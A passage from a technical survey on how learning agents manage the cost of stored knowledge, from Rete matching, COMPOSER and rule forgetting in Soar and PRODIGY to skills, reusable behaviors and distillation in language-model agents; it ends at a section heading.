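Another option is to accept rules that take a lot of computation to match and change what the matcher stores. Weitekamp took this approach because his agents, which learn from examples and from interactive teaching, regularly produced rules that Rete could not have handled. The worst cases occurred when an agent tried to generalize two rules that looked related but weren't. The resulting rule had so few constraints that almost any combination of objects could match it.

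Programmers who write rules by hand can avoid such cases. For example, they can split a rule that picks five different objects into five rules that each pick one and record the choice in working memory. An agent that writes its own rules has no programmer to split them this way.

Weitekamp's matcher, CORGI, first checks the relations between variables one pair at a time and records which objects can go together. It then produces complete matches on demand, starting with an object for the last variable and working backwards through these records, so it never stores whole combinations. Rule engines typically fire one rule per cycle, so they seldom need every match at once.

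For a rule about *K* objects and a working memory of *N* elements, CORGI's memory use grows in proportion to *K* × *N*². With five objects and 100 elements, CORGI needs on the order of 50,000 entries, compared with the ten billion combinations that Rete would store. Weitekamp reports that CORGI significantly outperformed the matchers of Soar and OPS5, an older rule language, on a simple task with many combinations.

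He claims the same quadratic bound for the time needed to find one match. This is plausible for the six-link route, because the first pass eliminates every cell that no route can reach, and the matcher can then trace any remaining cell back to the start without a dead end. The claim looks too strong for rules in general. A rule's conditions could require neighbouring regions on a map to have different colours, so finding a single match would mean colouring the map, which is NP-hard with three colours. A matcher that only compares pairs of regions in advance could still reach many dead ends.

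### Matching 100,000 rules

None of these methods prevents a large number of rules from slowing the system down. If each rule added 0.05 milliseconds to a step, 100,000 rules would add five seconds.

Doorenbos's *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems* (1995) examined a set of Soar agents, written by different people for different tasks, that each learned at least 100,000 rules. With the best existing matchers, matching time in these systems increased linearly with the number of rules, as Francis and Ram had assumed. This was partly because each change to working memory affected more and more rules as the agent learned. One agent, described in his earlier paper *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* (1993), learned 113,938 rules, which he believed was more than any other AI system had learned.

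Most of that work accomplished nothing. Suppose a delivery robot has learned 100,000 rules, each of which tests first for a different customer and then for rain. The robot is serving one customer when it starts to rain. Rete passes the new fact to the second condition of all 100,000 rules and looks in each for a partial match to join with it. Only the rule for the current customer has one, so the other 99,999 attempts are wasted.

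Doorenbos's remedy, called unlinking, disconnects a join from a source of new facts while the join cannot succeed. In the example, the matcher detaches the rain condition in every rule whose customer condition has no match. When it starts to rain, the matcher checks only one rule. When the robot turns to another customer, the customer condition in that customer's rule gains a match, and the matcher reconnects that rule's rain condition. The matcher still finds every match, because it skips only attempts that would fail.

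This version, called right unlinking, does not help if the conditions are in the opposite order. All 100,000 rules then test for rain first, so they share that part of the match, and then each tests for a different customer. When it starts to rain, Rete passes the new partial match to 100,000 joins, nearly all of which have no customer to pair it with. Left unlinking, which Doorenbos introduced in *Combining Left and Right Unlinking* (1994), disconnects those joins from the shared partial match until a suitable customer appears.

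The two methods can interfere with each other. If a join has neither a partial match nor a suitable fact, the matcher can disconnect it on either side but not both. With both sides disconnected, nothing that arrived on either side would prompt the matcher to reconnect the join, and the agent could miss a valid match. The matcher therefore has to leave one side connected, which causes some wasted match attempts. Doorenbos proved that his way of combining the two methods minimizes this interference.

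The combined matcher, Rete/UL, significantly reduced or eliminated the utility problem in all of Doorenbos's test systems. According to *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, his work showed that an agent could learn over a million rules while its matching time grew more slowly than the number of rules. These results were measured on particular Soar agents, and the proof about interference does not guarantee that every agent's matching time will grow slowly. Doorenbos claimed only that Rete/UL scales well on a much broader class of systems than earlier matchers do.

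Doorenbos deliberately concentrated on rules that each took little work to match. Unlinking would do little for the six-link rule on the grid, because its joins succeed thousands of times and the matcher cannot disconnect them. Kim and Rosenbloom's guarantee covers only one rule at a time. They expected to be able to combine their rules with Doorenbos's methods but had not yet analysed the combination, and their rules differ in structure from those he had tested unlinking on.

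## Deciding which learned rules to keep

Faster matching lets an agent keep more rules, but some will still take more time than they save. The agent can't identify these by judging each rule alone, because a rule's value depends on the other rules in the store and on the problems the agent will meet.

### Two good rules that are worse together

Suppose a delivery robot's planner often wastes time on routes over a bridge that turns out to be icy, and has learned two rules to prevent this. The ice rule rejects the bridge if a road sensor reports ice. The frost rule rejects it if the road is wet and the temperature is below zero. Both rules apply in the same cases. The bridge is icy in 100 out of 1,000 decisions. Each useless search takes 200 milliseconds, and each rule takes 5 milliseconds to test.

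| Rules in the store | Search time saved | Time spent testing | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice rule | 20 seconds | 5 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Frost rule | 20 seconds | 5 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Both | 20 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |

Adding the second rule increases the total time by 5 seconds. A monitor like PRODIGY's counts a rule's estimated savings every time the rule applies, so it would assign each rule a value of 15 seconds and keep both.

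Rules can also partly overlap. Chaudhry and Holder, in *An Empirical Approach to Solving the General Utility Problem in Speedup Learning*, describe two macro-operators that begin with the same action and continue differently. The planner tests that action's preconditions once for each macro-operator. If both macro-operators fail, the planner falls back on the original actions and tests the same preconditions again. A matcher that shares partial matches, as Rete does, can avoid some of this repetition.

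Markovitch and Scott's *Information Filtering* (1993) defines the utility of a piece of knowledge relative to a problem solver, a set of problems, the rest of the knowledge base and a measure of performance. To judge a new rule accurately, a program would have to try it with every subset of the existing rules. Twenty rules have more than a million subsets, and each subset would need many test problems. Greiner and Jurisica's *A Statistical Approach to Solving the EBL Utility Problem* (1992) shows that finding the best version of a problem solver is usually intractable, even if one knows how often each problem will occur. So practical systems instead improve the knowledge base one change at a time.

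### How COMPOSER tests a rule before adopting it

Jonathan Gratch and Gerald DeJong built COMPOSER on top of PRODIGY. PRODIGY's learning module proposes control rules, and COMPOSER decides which of them the planner should use. *COMPOSER* defines the utility of a planner as its average solution time with the sign reversed, weighting each problem by its probability:

utility(planner) = −Σ cost(planner, problem) × probability(problem)

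The incremental utility of a rule is the planner's utility with the rule minus its utility without it. A rule with positive incremental utility can still make some problems take longer to solve.

The obvious way to measure this is to solve each training problem with and without the rule. With 20 candidate rules, that would take 21 runs per problem. COMPOSER needs only one:

1. It solves the problem using the control rules it has already adopted.
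2. During the search, it tests the conditions of every candidate rule and records which ones hold, but it does not act on them.
3. Afterwards, it finds the parts of the search that each candidate would have prevented and adds up the time the planner spent there.
4. It subtracts the time spent testing the candidate. The difference is the rule's incremental utility on that problem.

COMPOSER averages these values over successive problems. When the evidence for one or more rules is strong enough, it adopts the rule with the highest average and discards its statistics on the other candidates, because it gathered them before the new rule changed the planner. It also drops candidates that are reliably harmful, but keeps its statistics on the rest because dropping a candidate does not change the planner.

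In the bridge example, both rules would at first look worth 15 seconds per 1,000 decisions. Once COMPOSER had adopted the ice rule, it would measure the frost rule again. The planner would no longer search routes over the icy bridge, so the frost rule would save no time and COMPOSER would eventually drop it.

The strength of evidence required depends on how much the savings vary. If a rule's average incremental utility over *n* problems is *m*, with standard deviation *s*, COMPOSER's test at 90% confidence is roughly:

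*n* > 2.7 × (*s*/*m*)²

A rule that saves 100 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 300, must be tested on about 25 problems. A rule that saves only 30 milliseconds with the same variation needs about 270. The test is approximate, so the true error rate can be slightly above or below the chosen level. Testing many candidates at once also makes it more likely that a harmful rule will pass by luck, although Gratch and DeJong had not found this to be a significant problem in practice.

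Training is slow because the planner has to test the candidate rules without benefiting from them. Preference rules are also hard for COMPOSER to evaluate. A rule that removes options can only shorten the search that COMPOSER recorded, but a preference rule might send the planner down a path it never explored. COMPOSER would have to run the planner again to measure how long that path takes.

### Results after 100 training problems

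Gratch and DeJong compared COMPOSER with several other ways of choosing rules in three domains. All the systems used PRODIGY's learning module, so they differed only in which proposed rules they kept. Each system learned from 100 randomly drawn problems and then solved 100 more from the same distribution. Gratch and DeJong repeated this eight times with different problems and averaged the results.

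A system called NONREC tested the idea behind STATIC, which learns control rules only from nonrecursive explanations. NONREC kept every nonrecursive rule that PRODIGY proposed. Another version, NONREC+UA, also applied PRODIGY's utility analysis to those rules. The table gives the seconds needed for the 100 test problems in two of the domains.

| System | AB-WORLD | BIN-WORLD |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 266 | 346 |
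| COMPOSER | 210 | 346 |
| PRODIGY/EBL | 311 | 6,020 |
| NONREC | 462 | 6,305 |
| NONREC+UA | 247 | 6,110 |

COMPOSER cut planning time in AB-WORLD by about a fifth, while PRODIGY/EBL's rules increased it by about a sixth. In BIN-WORLD, COMPOSER adopted no rules, and apparently none of the available rules would have helped. The other three systems kept a rule that took a very long time to match, and the planner became more than 17 times slower. In the third domain, Minton's version of the STRIPS robot world, COMPOSER was again the fastest and NONREC the slowest.

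These results are strong evidence that COMPOSER can avoid serious slowdowns. They don't show how common such slowdowns are, because Gratch and DeJong chose AB-WORLD and BIN-WORLD knowing that earlier methods had learned harmful rules there.

The experiment also tests STATIC's criterion rather than STATIC itself, which generates its own rules. Etzioni had reported that STATIC beat both PRODIGY/EBL and no learning in AB-WORLD, and Gratch and DeJong attributed the difference to the rules available to each system. They found that the best rules were nonrecursive, but so were many harmful ones. Nonrecursive explanations may therefore be a good place to look for useful rules, but the agent still has to measure each rule's effect.

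### Stronger guarantees need more problems

Subramanian and Hunter (1992), in *Measuring Utility and the Design of Provably Good EBL Algorithms*, gave an algorithm for estimating the average amount of computation needed to solve problems with a given set of rules, including redundant and recursive ones. The user chooses the estimate's error bound *ε* and confidence level *δ*. Subramanian and Hunter used these estimates to check for a property called separability, which ensures that redundant macro-operators speed up the system on a given distribution of problems.

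Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, shows roughly how many problems such estimates can require. If every problem takes between 0 and 10 seconds, about 600 randomly drawn problems are enough to estimate the average to within half a second with 90% confidence, and about 2,400 are enough to estimate it to within a quarter of a second. Subramanian and Hunter's algorithm may need fewer, but halving the permitted error generally requires about four times as many samples.

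Greiner and Jurisica's PALO method also improves a system one change at a time. It samples problems to decide whether each proposed change would help, and stops when no available change is likely to help much. Greiner and Jurisica state that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the final system's performance is within *ε* of a local optimum, meaning a system that no single permitted change would improve. A much better set of rules might still exist, but reaching it could require adding or removing several rules at once.

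Gratch and DeJong also tested PALO's adoption criterion in a system called PALO-RI. It adopted no rules in the first 100 training problems in any domain, so they let it continue until it had adopted one rule or seen 10,000 problems. In AB-WORLD, it eventually did better than COMPOSER, and they expected PALO to do better in general given enough examples.

PALO-RI was slow because it requires a rule's total savings to exceed a threshold that depends on the most the rule could save on any one problem. In AB-WORLD, Gratch and DeJong set that maximum at 15 seconds, although problems took less than 3 seconds on average without learning. COMPOSER's test uses the observed variation in savings, so it can reach a decision much sooner. COMPOSER tends to adopt rules with consistent savings first, even if a less consistent rule would save more on average.

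All these methods assume that the training problems come from the same distribution as later ones. If the robot moves to a town without bridges, a bound calculated from its earlier deliveries no longer applies to the ice rule's value.

### Stopping before the rules do harm

An agent can also keep every rule it learns but stop learning early. Holder and Chaudhry tested this in *Simple Selection of Utile Control Rules in Speedup Learning*, using a program that answers queries by chaining backwards through if-then rules. Each control rule recommended one of these if-then rules for a particular kind of goal and had a counter for its past successes. If several control rules applied, the program used the one with the highest count.

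After each training problem, Holder and Chaudhry counted the matches the program needed to solve a separate set of test problems. They averaged the results over 90 trials in the first two domains below and 30 in the others.

| Domain | Effect of training on the number of matches |
|---|---|
| Parsing simple sentences | Lowest after 4 training problems, then a steady rise |
| Family relationships, with extra artificial rules | Lowest after 3 training problems |
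| Towers of two blocks | No further change after the first training problem |
| Towers of two, three or four blocks | A fall followed by a rise |

Holder and Chaudhry attributed the shape of these curves to the order in which the program learns useful rules. The first few problems usually contain the most common goals, so the program learns rules for those early. Later rules cover rarer cases, and the program must search through them even when it is working on common goals, which slows it down. In the mixed tower problems, for example, rules learned from the harder problems interfered with the search for rules that suited the easier ones. They compared this to overfitting in inductive learning, where a program learns accidental patterns in its examples.

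They proposed that the program keep learning until its performance on the test problems gets worse. However, the point at which the program is fastest is not always easy to recognize. In the parsing domain, the first training problem made the program slower and later ones made it faster, so stopping at the first setback would have been too soon. The program would have to continue past its fastest point and then go back to the rules it had there.

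The method needs few training problems, but it still needs enough test problems to represent the work the agent will do. It also can't separate a good rule from a bad one learned at the same time. Holder and Chaudhry had not compared the resulting speed with COMPOSER's. Their domains were also small, so the finding that fewer than five training problems are enough may not hold in larger ones.

### Forgetting

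An agent that deletes rules can wait to judge each one until it has data on how often the rule applies, how it affects the search and how it interacts with other rules. In one of Minton's domains, PRODIGY initially estimated that 69 control rules would be useful, but measurements during later problem solving supported only 19. The drawback of waiting is that the agent keeps harmful rules while it collects the evidence.

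In *The Role of Forgetting in Learning*, Markovitch and Scott (1988) described experiments with FUNES, a program that learned macro-operators for moving through a space of states. Most of what FUNES learned had negative value, even though the knowledge was correct and came from similar problems. In their later article, they report that FUNES became much more efficient when they deleted the macro-operators that scored poorly on search effort saved and frequency of use. Deleting macro-operators at random worked just as well.

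Random deletion worked because FUNES had learned so many macro-operators that it usually had several routes between the same two states. Deleting a macro-operator usually left another route and gave the search fewer options to try. The result depends on this high redundancy. If a planner had only one rule for avoiding a common dead end, random deletion could remove it and bring back all the search it had prevented.

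An agent can also keep a rule but switch it off for certain problems. Markovitch and Scott built LASSY, which stores results that a program has already proved and reuses them in later proofs. The stored results help when the program can prove its current subgoal. When it can't, it has to try every option before it gives up, and the stored results add more options. LASSY therefore ignores them when a subgoal is likely to fail.

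Kennedy and De Jong (2003), in *Characteristics of Long-term Learning in Soar*, ran Soar agents on long series of problems with learning always on. A blocks world with four blocks has 5,329 possible problems. In five runs of 500 random problems, the agent learned its last chunk between the 13th and 76th problem. By then it had met only a small fraction of the possible problems, so its chunks must have been general enough to cover the rest of the run.

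An agent that keeps meeting new situations may never reach a stable set of rules. Kennedy and De Jong reanalysed data from a message-routing agent that Doorenbos had run on 6,550 problems, all of them different. The agent reasoned in 20 problem spaces. It never produced a chunk in two of them, stopped learning in nine and was close to stopping in two more, but in the other seven it settled into learning at a constant rate.

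Kennedy and De Jong also counted how often agents used their chunks. One agent solved 400 physics problems, another learned to classify chess positions, and a third controlled a simulated tank.

| Number of chunks | Physics | Chess positions | Tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 1,373 | 500 | 4,437 |
| Used at least once | 756 (55%) | 228 (46%) | 2,591 (58%) |
| Used more than 10 times | 31 (2%) | 66 (13%) | 1,130 (25%) |

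About half the chunks had never been of any use, but Soar still had to match them. The physics agent mostly used chunks it had just learned, because it looked ahead at possible moves and reused the resulting chunks when it chose one. But deleting every old chunk would be risky, because the agent also used chunks from every earlier part of the run and relied on them more as time went on. Kennedy and De Jong then modified Soar based on these findings, and they describe the result as an effective approach to the utility problem.

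These counts give only the frequency in Minton's formula, not the time that each chunk saves.

Derbinsky and Laird (2013), in *Effective and efficient forgetting of learned knowledge*, considered what the agent would lose by deleting a rule. Their policy removes knowledge that the agent is not actively using and could probably rebuild. The policy suits chunking well because an agent that needs a deleted chunk can deliberate and learn it again. The agent loses only the time this takes, provided that it still has the knowledge it reasoned from. They applied the policy to rules in an agent that played Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, and found that the agent could forget rules and still play competently.

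Forgetting can also help an agent replace outdated rules. For example, if the agent forgets a chunk that contains a shop's old closing time and later rebuilds it, the new chunk will contain the current closing time. But errors that come from the reasoning or from chunking itself will return. A policy that forgets unused rules may also keep an outdated rule for as long as the agent applies it.

### Storing whole cases instead

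Besides deleting rules, an agent can limit the time it spends searching its store by retrieving from it less often. Francis and Ram calculate that a case-based system can tolerate much slower retrieval than a planner with control rules, because it retrieves only one case per problem.

The time limit for retrieving a case is the limit for matching rules at one situation multiplied by the number of steps that remain after learning. In the earlier example, where learning cut 1,000 steps to 100 and the planner could keep at most 180 control rules, a case-based system could hold 18,000 cases if each took as long to test as a rule. If only ten steps remained, the limit for retrieving a case would be only ten times larger than the limit for matching rules, because the planner would test its rules at fewer situations.

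The comparison holds only if both methods remove the same number of steps. Francis and Ram also pointed out that adaptation can change several parts of a plan at once, so each step may take longer than a step in an ordinary search. The two methods may also need different numbers of stored items to learn from the same problems. If the system has no suitable case, it spends time on retrieval and then has to search from the beginning anyway. A system that went back to its library several times during adaptation would also lose much of the advantage.

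A library of cases can still grow until it slows the system down. Francis and Ram cited reports that cases produced speed-ups up to ten times as large as control rules did, but noted that few researchers had tested very large libraries. A matcher like Doorenbos's would also reduce this advantage. Cases should therefore help most when problems closely resemble earlier ones, adaptation is quick and the alternative is a planner with a slow matcher and a long search.

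### A procedure for choosing a policy

1. Measure total solution time with and without the learned rules on problems like those the agent will meet. If learning helps and the agent has nearly stopped adding rules, keep them all.
2. If learning slows the agent down, look for a single rule that takes most of the matching time. Rewrite or remove it before deleting anything else.
3. If the mix of problems is stable and about a hundred training problems are available, test rules as COMPOSER does. Use a stricter test such as PALO's only if the agent can afford thousands of problems and a bad rule would do lasting harm.
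4. If training problems are scarce but a good test set exists, keep every rule, continue for a few problems past the lowest point and restore the rules from that point.
5. If the agent keeps meeting new kinds of problem, let it learn freely and delete rules that it rarely uses and can rebuild. Keep any rule whose original reasoning or instructions are no longer available, and any rule the agent would need faster than it could deliberate.
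6. If whole problems recur with small changes, compare the best set of rules with a library of cases, and include retrieval and adaptation in the measured time.

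## Storing the results of deliberation in language-model agents

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This meaning of "token" is unrelated to its use in research on Rete, where it means a partial match. Models usually answer hard questions better if they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. Like reasoning in a Soar substate, writing the trace takes time at the moment of decision. Answering a question does not change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so the model will often repeat much of the same reasoning on the next similar problem.

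Developers can save the result of a trace as text or code, which an agent retrieves and reads when a similar problem comes up. They can also train the model further, changing its weights so that it directly gives answers it once needed a long trace to reach.

### Turning reasoning traces into written procedures

Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive Reuse*, had a language model extract reusable advice from its own mathematical reasoning. They call each piece of advice a behavior, and the model produces it in three steps:

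1. The model solves a problem and saves the trace.
2. It reads the problem and solution again, looks for mistakes, and suggests general advice that would have shortened the work or prevented an error.
3. It turns these suggestions into behaviors, each with a name and a short instruction, and adds them to a handbook.

For a new problem, a program retrieves relevant behaviors and gives them to the model with the question. In one problem, the model had to find the probability that the product of two dice is a multiple of 5. Its first attempt risked counting the case of two fives twice. The model avoided this with a behavior called "inclusion-exclusion", which adds the probabilities of two events and subtracts the probability that both happen. The result is 6/36 + 6/36 − 1/36, or 11/36.

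Didolkar and colleagues tested two models on two sets of problems. For the MATH benchmark, the handbook held 785 behaviors from 1,000 training problems, and the program retrieved those on the same topic as the question, such as geometry. For the AIME, an American mathematics competition, they generated 16 traces for each of 60 problems from 2022 and 2023, which yielded 1,457 behaviors. For each problem from 2024 and 2025, the program retrieved the 40 behaviors closest in meaning. With behaviors, the models wrote up to 46% fewer tokens, with about the same or better accuracy.

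The largest saving, 46%, counts only the tokens that the models wrote. They also had to read the behaviors, which is faster and usually cheaper per token than writing. Suppose 40 behaviors come to 2,000 tokens and reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one. Reading the behaviors then costs as much as writing 400 tokens. A 46% saving is 4,600 tokens on a problem that normally takes 10,000, but only 230 on one that takes 500, where the model would do better without the behaviors. As in Minton's formula, the net saving depends on which problems the agent meets. Building the AIME handbook also took 960 traces of up to 16,384 tokens each, so the savings would exceed that initial expense only if the agent met many such problems.

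Behaviors can also improve accuracy without saving tokens. In another experiment, the model made 16 short attempts at a problem, wrote behaviors based on them, and tried the same problem again with those behaviors. It was up to 10% more accurate than when it criticized and revised an earlier attempt, but it wrote more tokens. Behaviors had an advantage in this comparison, because they drew on 16 attempts and the revision drew on only one.

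### Skills written by people and by agents

Agents that write software or do other work on a computer often store procedures as skills. A skill is a folder with a file of instructions and sometimes scripts, templates or reference material. The agent can use a short description to decide whether to open the skill. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skills, probably with some duplicates, and measured how much skills help.

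Their benchmark has 87 tasks, such as detecting network intrusions and analysing company filings, with automatic tests of the results. They ran 18 combinations of a language model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files and tools. Curated skills, which contributors took from public repositories or wrote from their own experience, raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. In three of the combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills before each task. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

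| Agent | Pass rate without skills | Change with curated skills | Change with its own skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | +24.8 | −11.5 |

Writing their own skills made all three agents perform worse. This result doesn't test compilation, because the agents wrote the skills before attempting the tasks and had no solved case to work from. Li and colleagues attributed some of the losses to wrong instructions in the skills and the rest to problems outside the skills themselves: sometimes the agent never found the skill it had written, and sometimes it wrote the skill instead of working on the task.

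Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so the average gain from curated skills is probably higher than it would be on tasks in general. The loss from self-written skills also varies between versions of the benchmark. *SoK* (2026), a survey of skills in language-model agents, reports an average loss of only 1.3 points on an earlier version and warns that the figures come mainly from one benchmark that has not been peer-reviewed.

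Generated skills did better in *SkillLearnBench* (2026), which compares four ways of generating them. The benchmark separates a seed instance of each task from further instances held back for testing, so it comes closer to testing learning from one case. Agents did better with skills from any of the four methods than with no skills. But on software engineering tasks, they reached 39% accuracy with skills from the method that was best on average, and 81% with human-written skills. The generated skills often left out essential content, and the agents ignored some of them. Stronger models did not reliably write better skills. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) describes a system that creates and manages its own skills. It reports that these skills also helped on *SkillLearnBench*, but less than human-written ones.

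A skill might also change an agent's performance merely by giving the model more text to read. Li and colleagues acknowledged that they had not ruled this out for curated skills. Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, tested it for generated skills, using one skill for each of four stages of data analysis. The skills did not reliably improve performance over the task description alone, and they performed about as well as irrelevant text of matching length and format. The study shows why comparing a skill only with no skill is not enough, though it covers too few skills to show that generated skills are generally useless.

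### Larger libraries

A growing library does not necessarily slow a language-model agent the way a growing store of control rules slowed PRODIGY. In the AIME experiments, the model reads 40 behaviors whether the handbook holds 1,457 or a million, and the program retrieves them only once, before the model starts. In this respect, the setup resembles the case-based systems that Francis and Ram considered less prone to the utility problem.

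Because the model retrieves behaviors only once, it cannot fetch another if it gets stuck halfway through. Similar behaviors may also crowd out useful ones as the handbook grows. The 60 AIME problems yielded about 24 behaviors each, so a few closely related problems could fill all 40 places. Didolkar and colleagues expect their retrieval method to scale, but they have not tested it on a large handbook that covers many subjects.

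Giving the agent too much advice may reduce the benefit. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points, those with two or three gained 19.0, and those with four or more gained only 10.1. Standard-length skills added 21.5 points, while the most comprehensive ones added 0.7. These figures compare different tasks, so the tasks with many or long skills may just have been harder to help with. They also don't show what happens to one agent as its library grows.

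Curated skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by as much as 7.4 points. Li and colleagues examined some of these runs and found skills that prescribed an unnecessarily heavy procedure, displaced a better method the agent would otherwise have used, or led the agent to use a solver it could not debug. Displacing a better method resembles the Einstellung effect.

To prevent this, Li and colleagues propose that every skill include its expected cost, the situations it suits and a lighter alternative. The agent could then check this information, which resembles a compiled rule's conditions and match cost, before following the skill. These would be the skill author's estimates, so someone would still have to measure whether the skill helped.

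An agent that builds a library from past work also has to write procedures for tasks it hasn't seen. In *SkillGenBench*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test this separately from writing a skill for a known task. They report large differences between methods and models, and stress the difficulty of distilling a reusable library in advance.

### Training the model to answer directly

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) described their method as a way to "compile" reasoning into a model. System 2 and System 1 are psychologists' names for deliberate and automatic thinking. They had a model answer questions with a slow method, discarded the intermediate text, and trained the same model to give the final answers directly.

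The researchers had no answer key, so they filtered the training examples by consistency. For some tasks, they ran the slow method several times and kept the majority answer. For others, they kept an answer only if it stayed the same after a change that should not matter, such as swapping the order of two options.

The table gives their results for Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model. The scores are accuracy, except in the judging task, where they measure agreement with human judges. The last column compares the average number of tokens the model wrote using the slow method with the average after training.

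| Task | Direct answers before training | Slow method | Direct answers after training | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 42 → 26 |
| Track a coin through several flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 112 → 50 |
| Answer trivia despite a biased prompt | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% | 147 → 56 |
| Judge which of two replies is better | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% | 2,118 → 4 |
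| Solve arithmetic word problems | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% | 270 → 18 |

The judging task shows the largest saving. The slow method listed criteria, assessed the replies on each one and combined the scores. After training, the model needed only four tokens and agreed with people more often.

In three tasks, the trained model did better than the slow method it had learned from, whereas a chunk can at best reproduce the substate's result. On the last-letter task, where "Edgar Bob" should become "rb", the slow method answered 44.5% of the questions correctly and the trained model 98%, so they must have disagreed on more than half. The trained model would therefore fail the Soar manual's definition of correctness, despite being right much more often.

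Compiled reasoning can't be credited with all of this improvement. Filtering explains part of the gain, since accuracy reached only 87.5% without it. Practice at the task probably explains another part, since accuracy still rose from 30% to 69.5% when Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way.

Training failed completely on the arithmetic problems, where the slow method was an ordinary chain of thought. Only 57% of the training answers were correct, but these errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the model learned to do the last-letter task well even though about half of its unfiltered training answers were probably wrong. Yu and colleagues suggested that the arithmetic problems require a different kind of reasoning, and left open how to predict which tasks can be distilled. The limit in Soar is easier to identify, because a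 rule's conditions cannot contain a calculation.

Yu and colleagues also cite an approach by Deng and colleagues that removes the written steps gradually during training. It works much better than removing them all at once but does not match a full chain of thought. Researchers have since come closer to matching it on the same arithmetic problems by having the model carry intermediate steps as internal vectors instead of words. The 2024 result therefore shows that one training method failed, not that models can never learn to solve such problems without writing out the steps.

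Didolkar and colleagues instead trained models to reason more concisely. A large model solved problems with behaviors in its context, and four smaller models learned from its traces. Neither the training questions nor the test questions included the behaviors. On the AIME problems, the smaller models wrote fewer tokens than models trained on ordinary traces and were more accurate at almost every token limit. The two sets of training answers were 44.4% and 42.7% correct, so better answers are unlikely to explain the difference. The smaller models still write out their reasoning, but they have learned guidance about how to do it.

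### How these methods compare with compiling a rule

Storing procedures as text and training on direct answers both reduce later deliberation, as chunking and explanation-based learning do, but they bear much less resemblance to the individual steps of compilation.

| Step | Behaviors and skills | Training on direct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Derive conditions from an explanation | A model or person judges when the advice applies | The examples influence when the model gives an answer, but nobody states the conditions |
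| Check the result | The model's own critique, or tests of finished tasks | Agreement between repeated answers |
| Measure utility | Tokens and accuracy with a whole handbook or set of skills | Tokens and accuracy on a whole task |
| Remove a bad result | Delete the text | Train the model again or restore an earlier version |

A reasoning trace resembles an explanation, but these methods don't work backwards through it to find which facts the answer depended on. The model that writes behaviors leaves out details only because it is prompted to write general advice, so it can also leave out a condition that matters. Didolkar and colleagues built their handbook for MATH from every trace, including those with wrong answers. A wrong trace can still yield good advice, since the model looks for mistakes when it reflects, but the advice does not follow deductively from the trace.

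Applying a stored procedure is also less certain than firing a rule, because a model can retrieve a behavior or open a skill and then not follow it. This makes the savings less predictable, but it also allows the model to detect when a procedure doesn't fit the task.

The Soar manual describes checking a learned rule by suppressing it and letting the agent deliberate. This check is also easy for skills stored as text, because a developer can run the agent with and without a skill, as Li and colleagues did. Their automatic tests also reveal cases where the skill and the agent's own reasoning are both wrong, which comparing the two would miss. The check is harder when the results are stored through training, which changes the weights that produced the original reasoning, so a developer has to keep a copy of the earlier model for comparison.

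PRODIGY's monitor estimated the value of each stored item, but none of the experiments described here on behaviors, skills or direct answers does so. Didolkar and colleagues measured the effect of the handbook as a whole, so a few behaviors might account for most of the savings. COMPOSER's methods for selecting control rules could in principle apply to skills, but testing a skill would take longer. COMPOSER could estimate a rule's effect from a search it had already recorded, while a developer would have to run the agent again to see how it behaves with a new skill.

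### Language models that answer Soar's impasses

A language model can also supply knowledge that Soar then compiles. *CogRec* (2025) describes a recommendation agent in which Soar makes the decisions. When Soar's rules don't settle what to do, the agent prompts a language model with a description of the impasse. Chunking then turns the model's solution into a production rule, so the agent should not have to query the model again in similar situations.

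Soar cannot backtrace through the reasoning by which a language model reached its answer. Suppose a user who likes crime films wants something to watch with a young child, and the model suggests an animated mystery. By the manual's account of chunking, the rule would depend on where the designer puts this answer:

- If the answer belongs to the superstate, the chunk tests for it. The agent then has to ask the model again before the rule can fire.
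- If the answer is local to the substate, the chunk does not test for it. Unless other rules in the substate test for the child, the agent may learn to recommend the animated mystery to everyone who likes crime films.

Designers face the same choice when an agent learns from instructions, and the same remedy should work. They can write rules in the substate that test the relevant facts about the user. But they have to know which facts are relevant, and the model may have relied on different ones.

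A rule learned this way can also preserve an accidental choice. A language model may suggest different films when asked the same question twice. Soar cannot detect a random choice made inside the language model, so the chunk would repeat the first answer indefinitely.

Like the agent in Rosenbloom and Aasman's experiments with uncertain premises, a language-model agent that stores the results of its deliberation can gain knowledge as well as speed, but it may also treat a rule from a doubtful source as certain.

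*Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a design for a Soar robot in which a language model translates between ordinary language and Soar's symbols and supplies common-sense knowledge. Soar checks the model's answers against its own knowledge of the current situation. The robot could reject a suggestion to fetch a cup from the dishwasher if it had stored the fact that the kitchen has no dishwasher. It could not catch mistakes about things missing from its knowledge, the cases where it most needs the model. The developers had so far done little to connect a language model to this agent, although they had worked on several other projects in which an agent gathers knowledge from one.

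## Inspecting an agent whose reasoning has been compiled

Someone who finds a compiled rule in an agent may want to know what the rule does, why the agent learned it, and whether those reasons still hold. The text of the kitchen robot's pantry chunk covers only the first: if the robot is holding a can, put the can in the pantry. The robot learned this because a person told it to, but the designer kept the instruction out of the chunk. The person has since decided on the cupboard, which the text doesn't show either. An inspector needs a record of the learning to find out why the robot learned the chunk, and also needs to know what the person wants now to find out whether the reason still holds.

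### Walking back from a chunk with Soar's explain command

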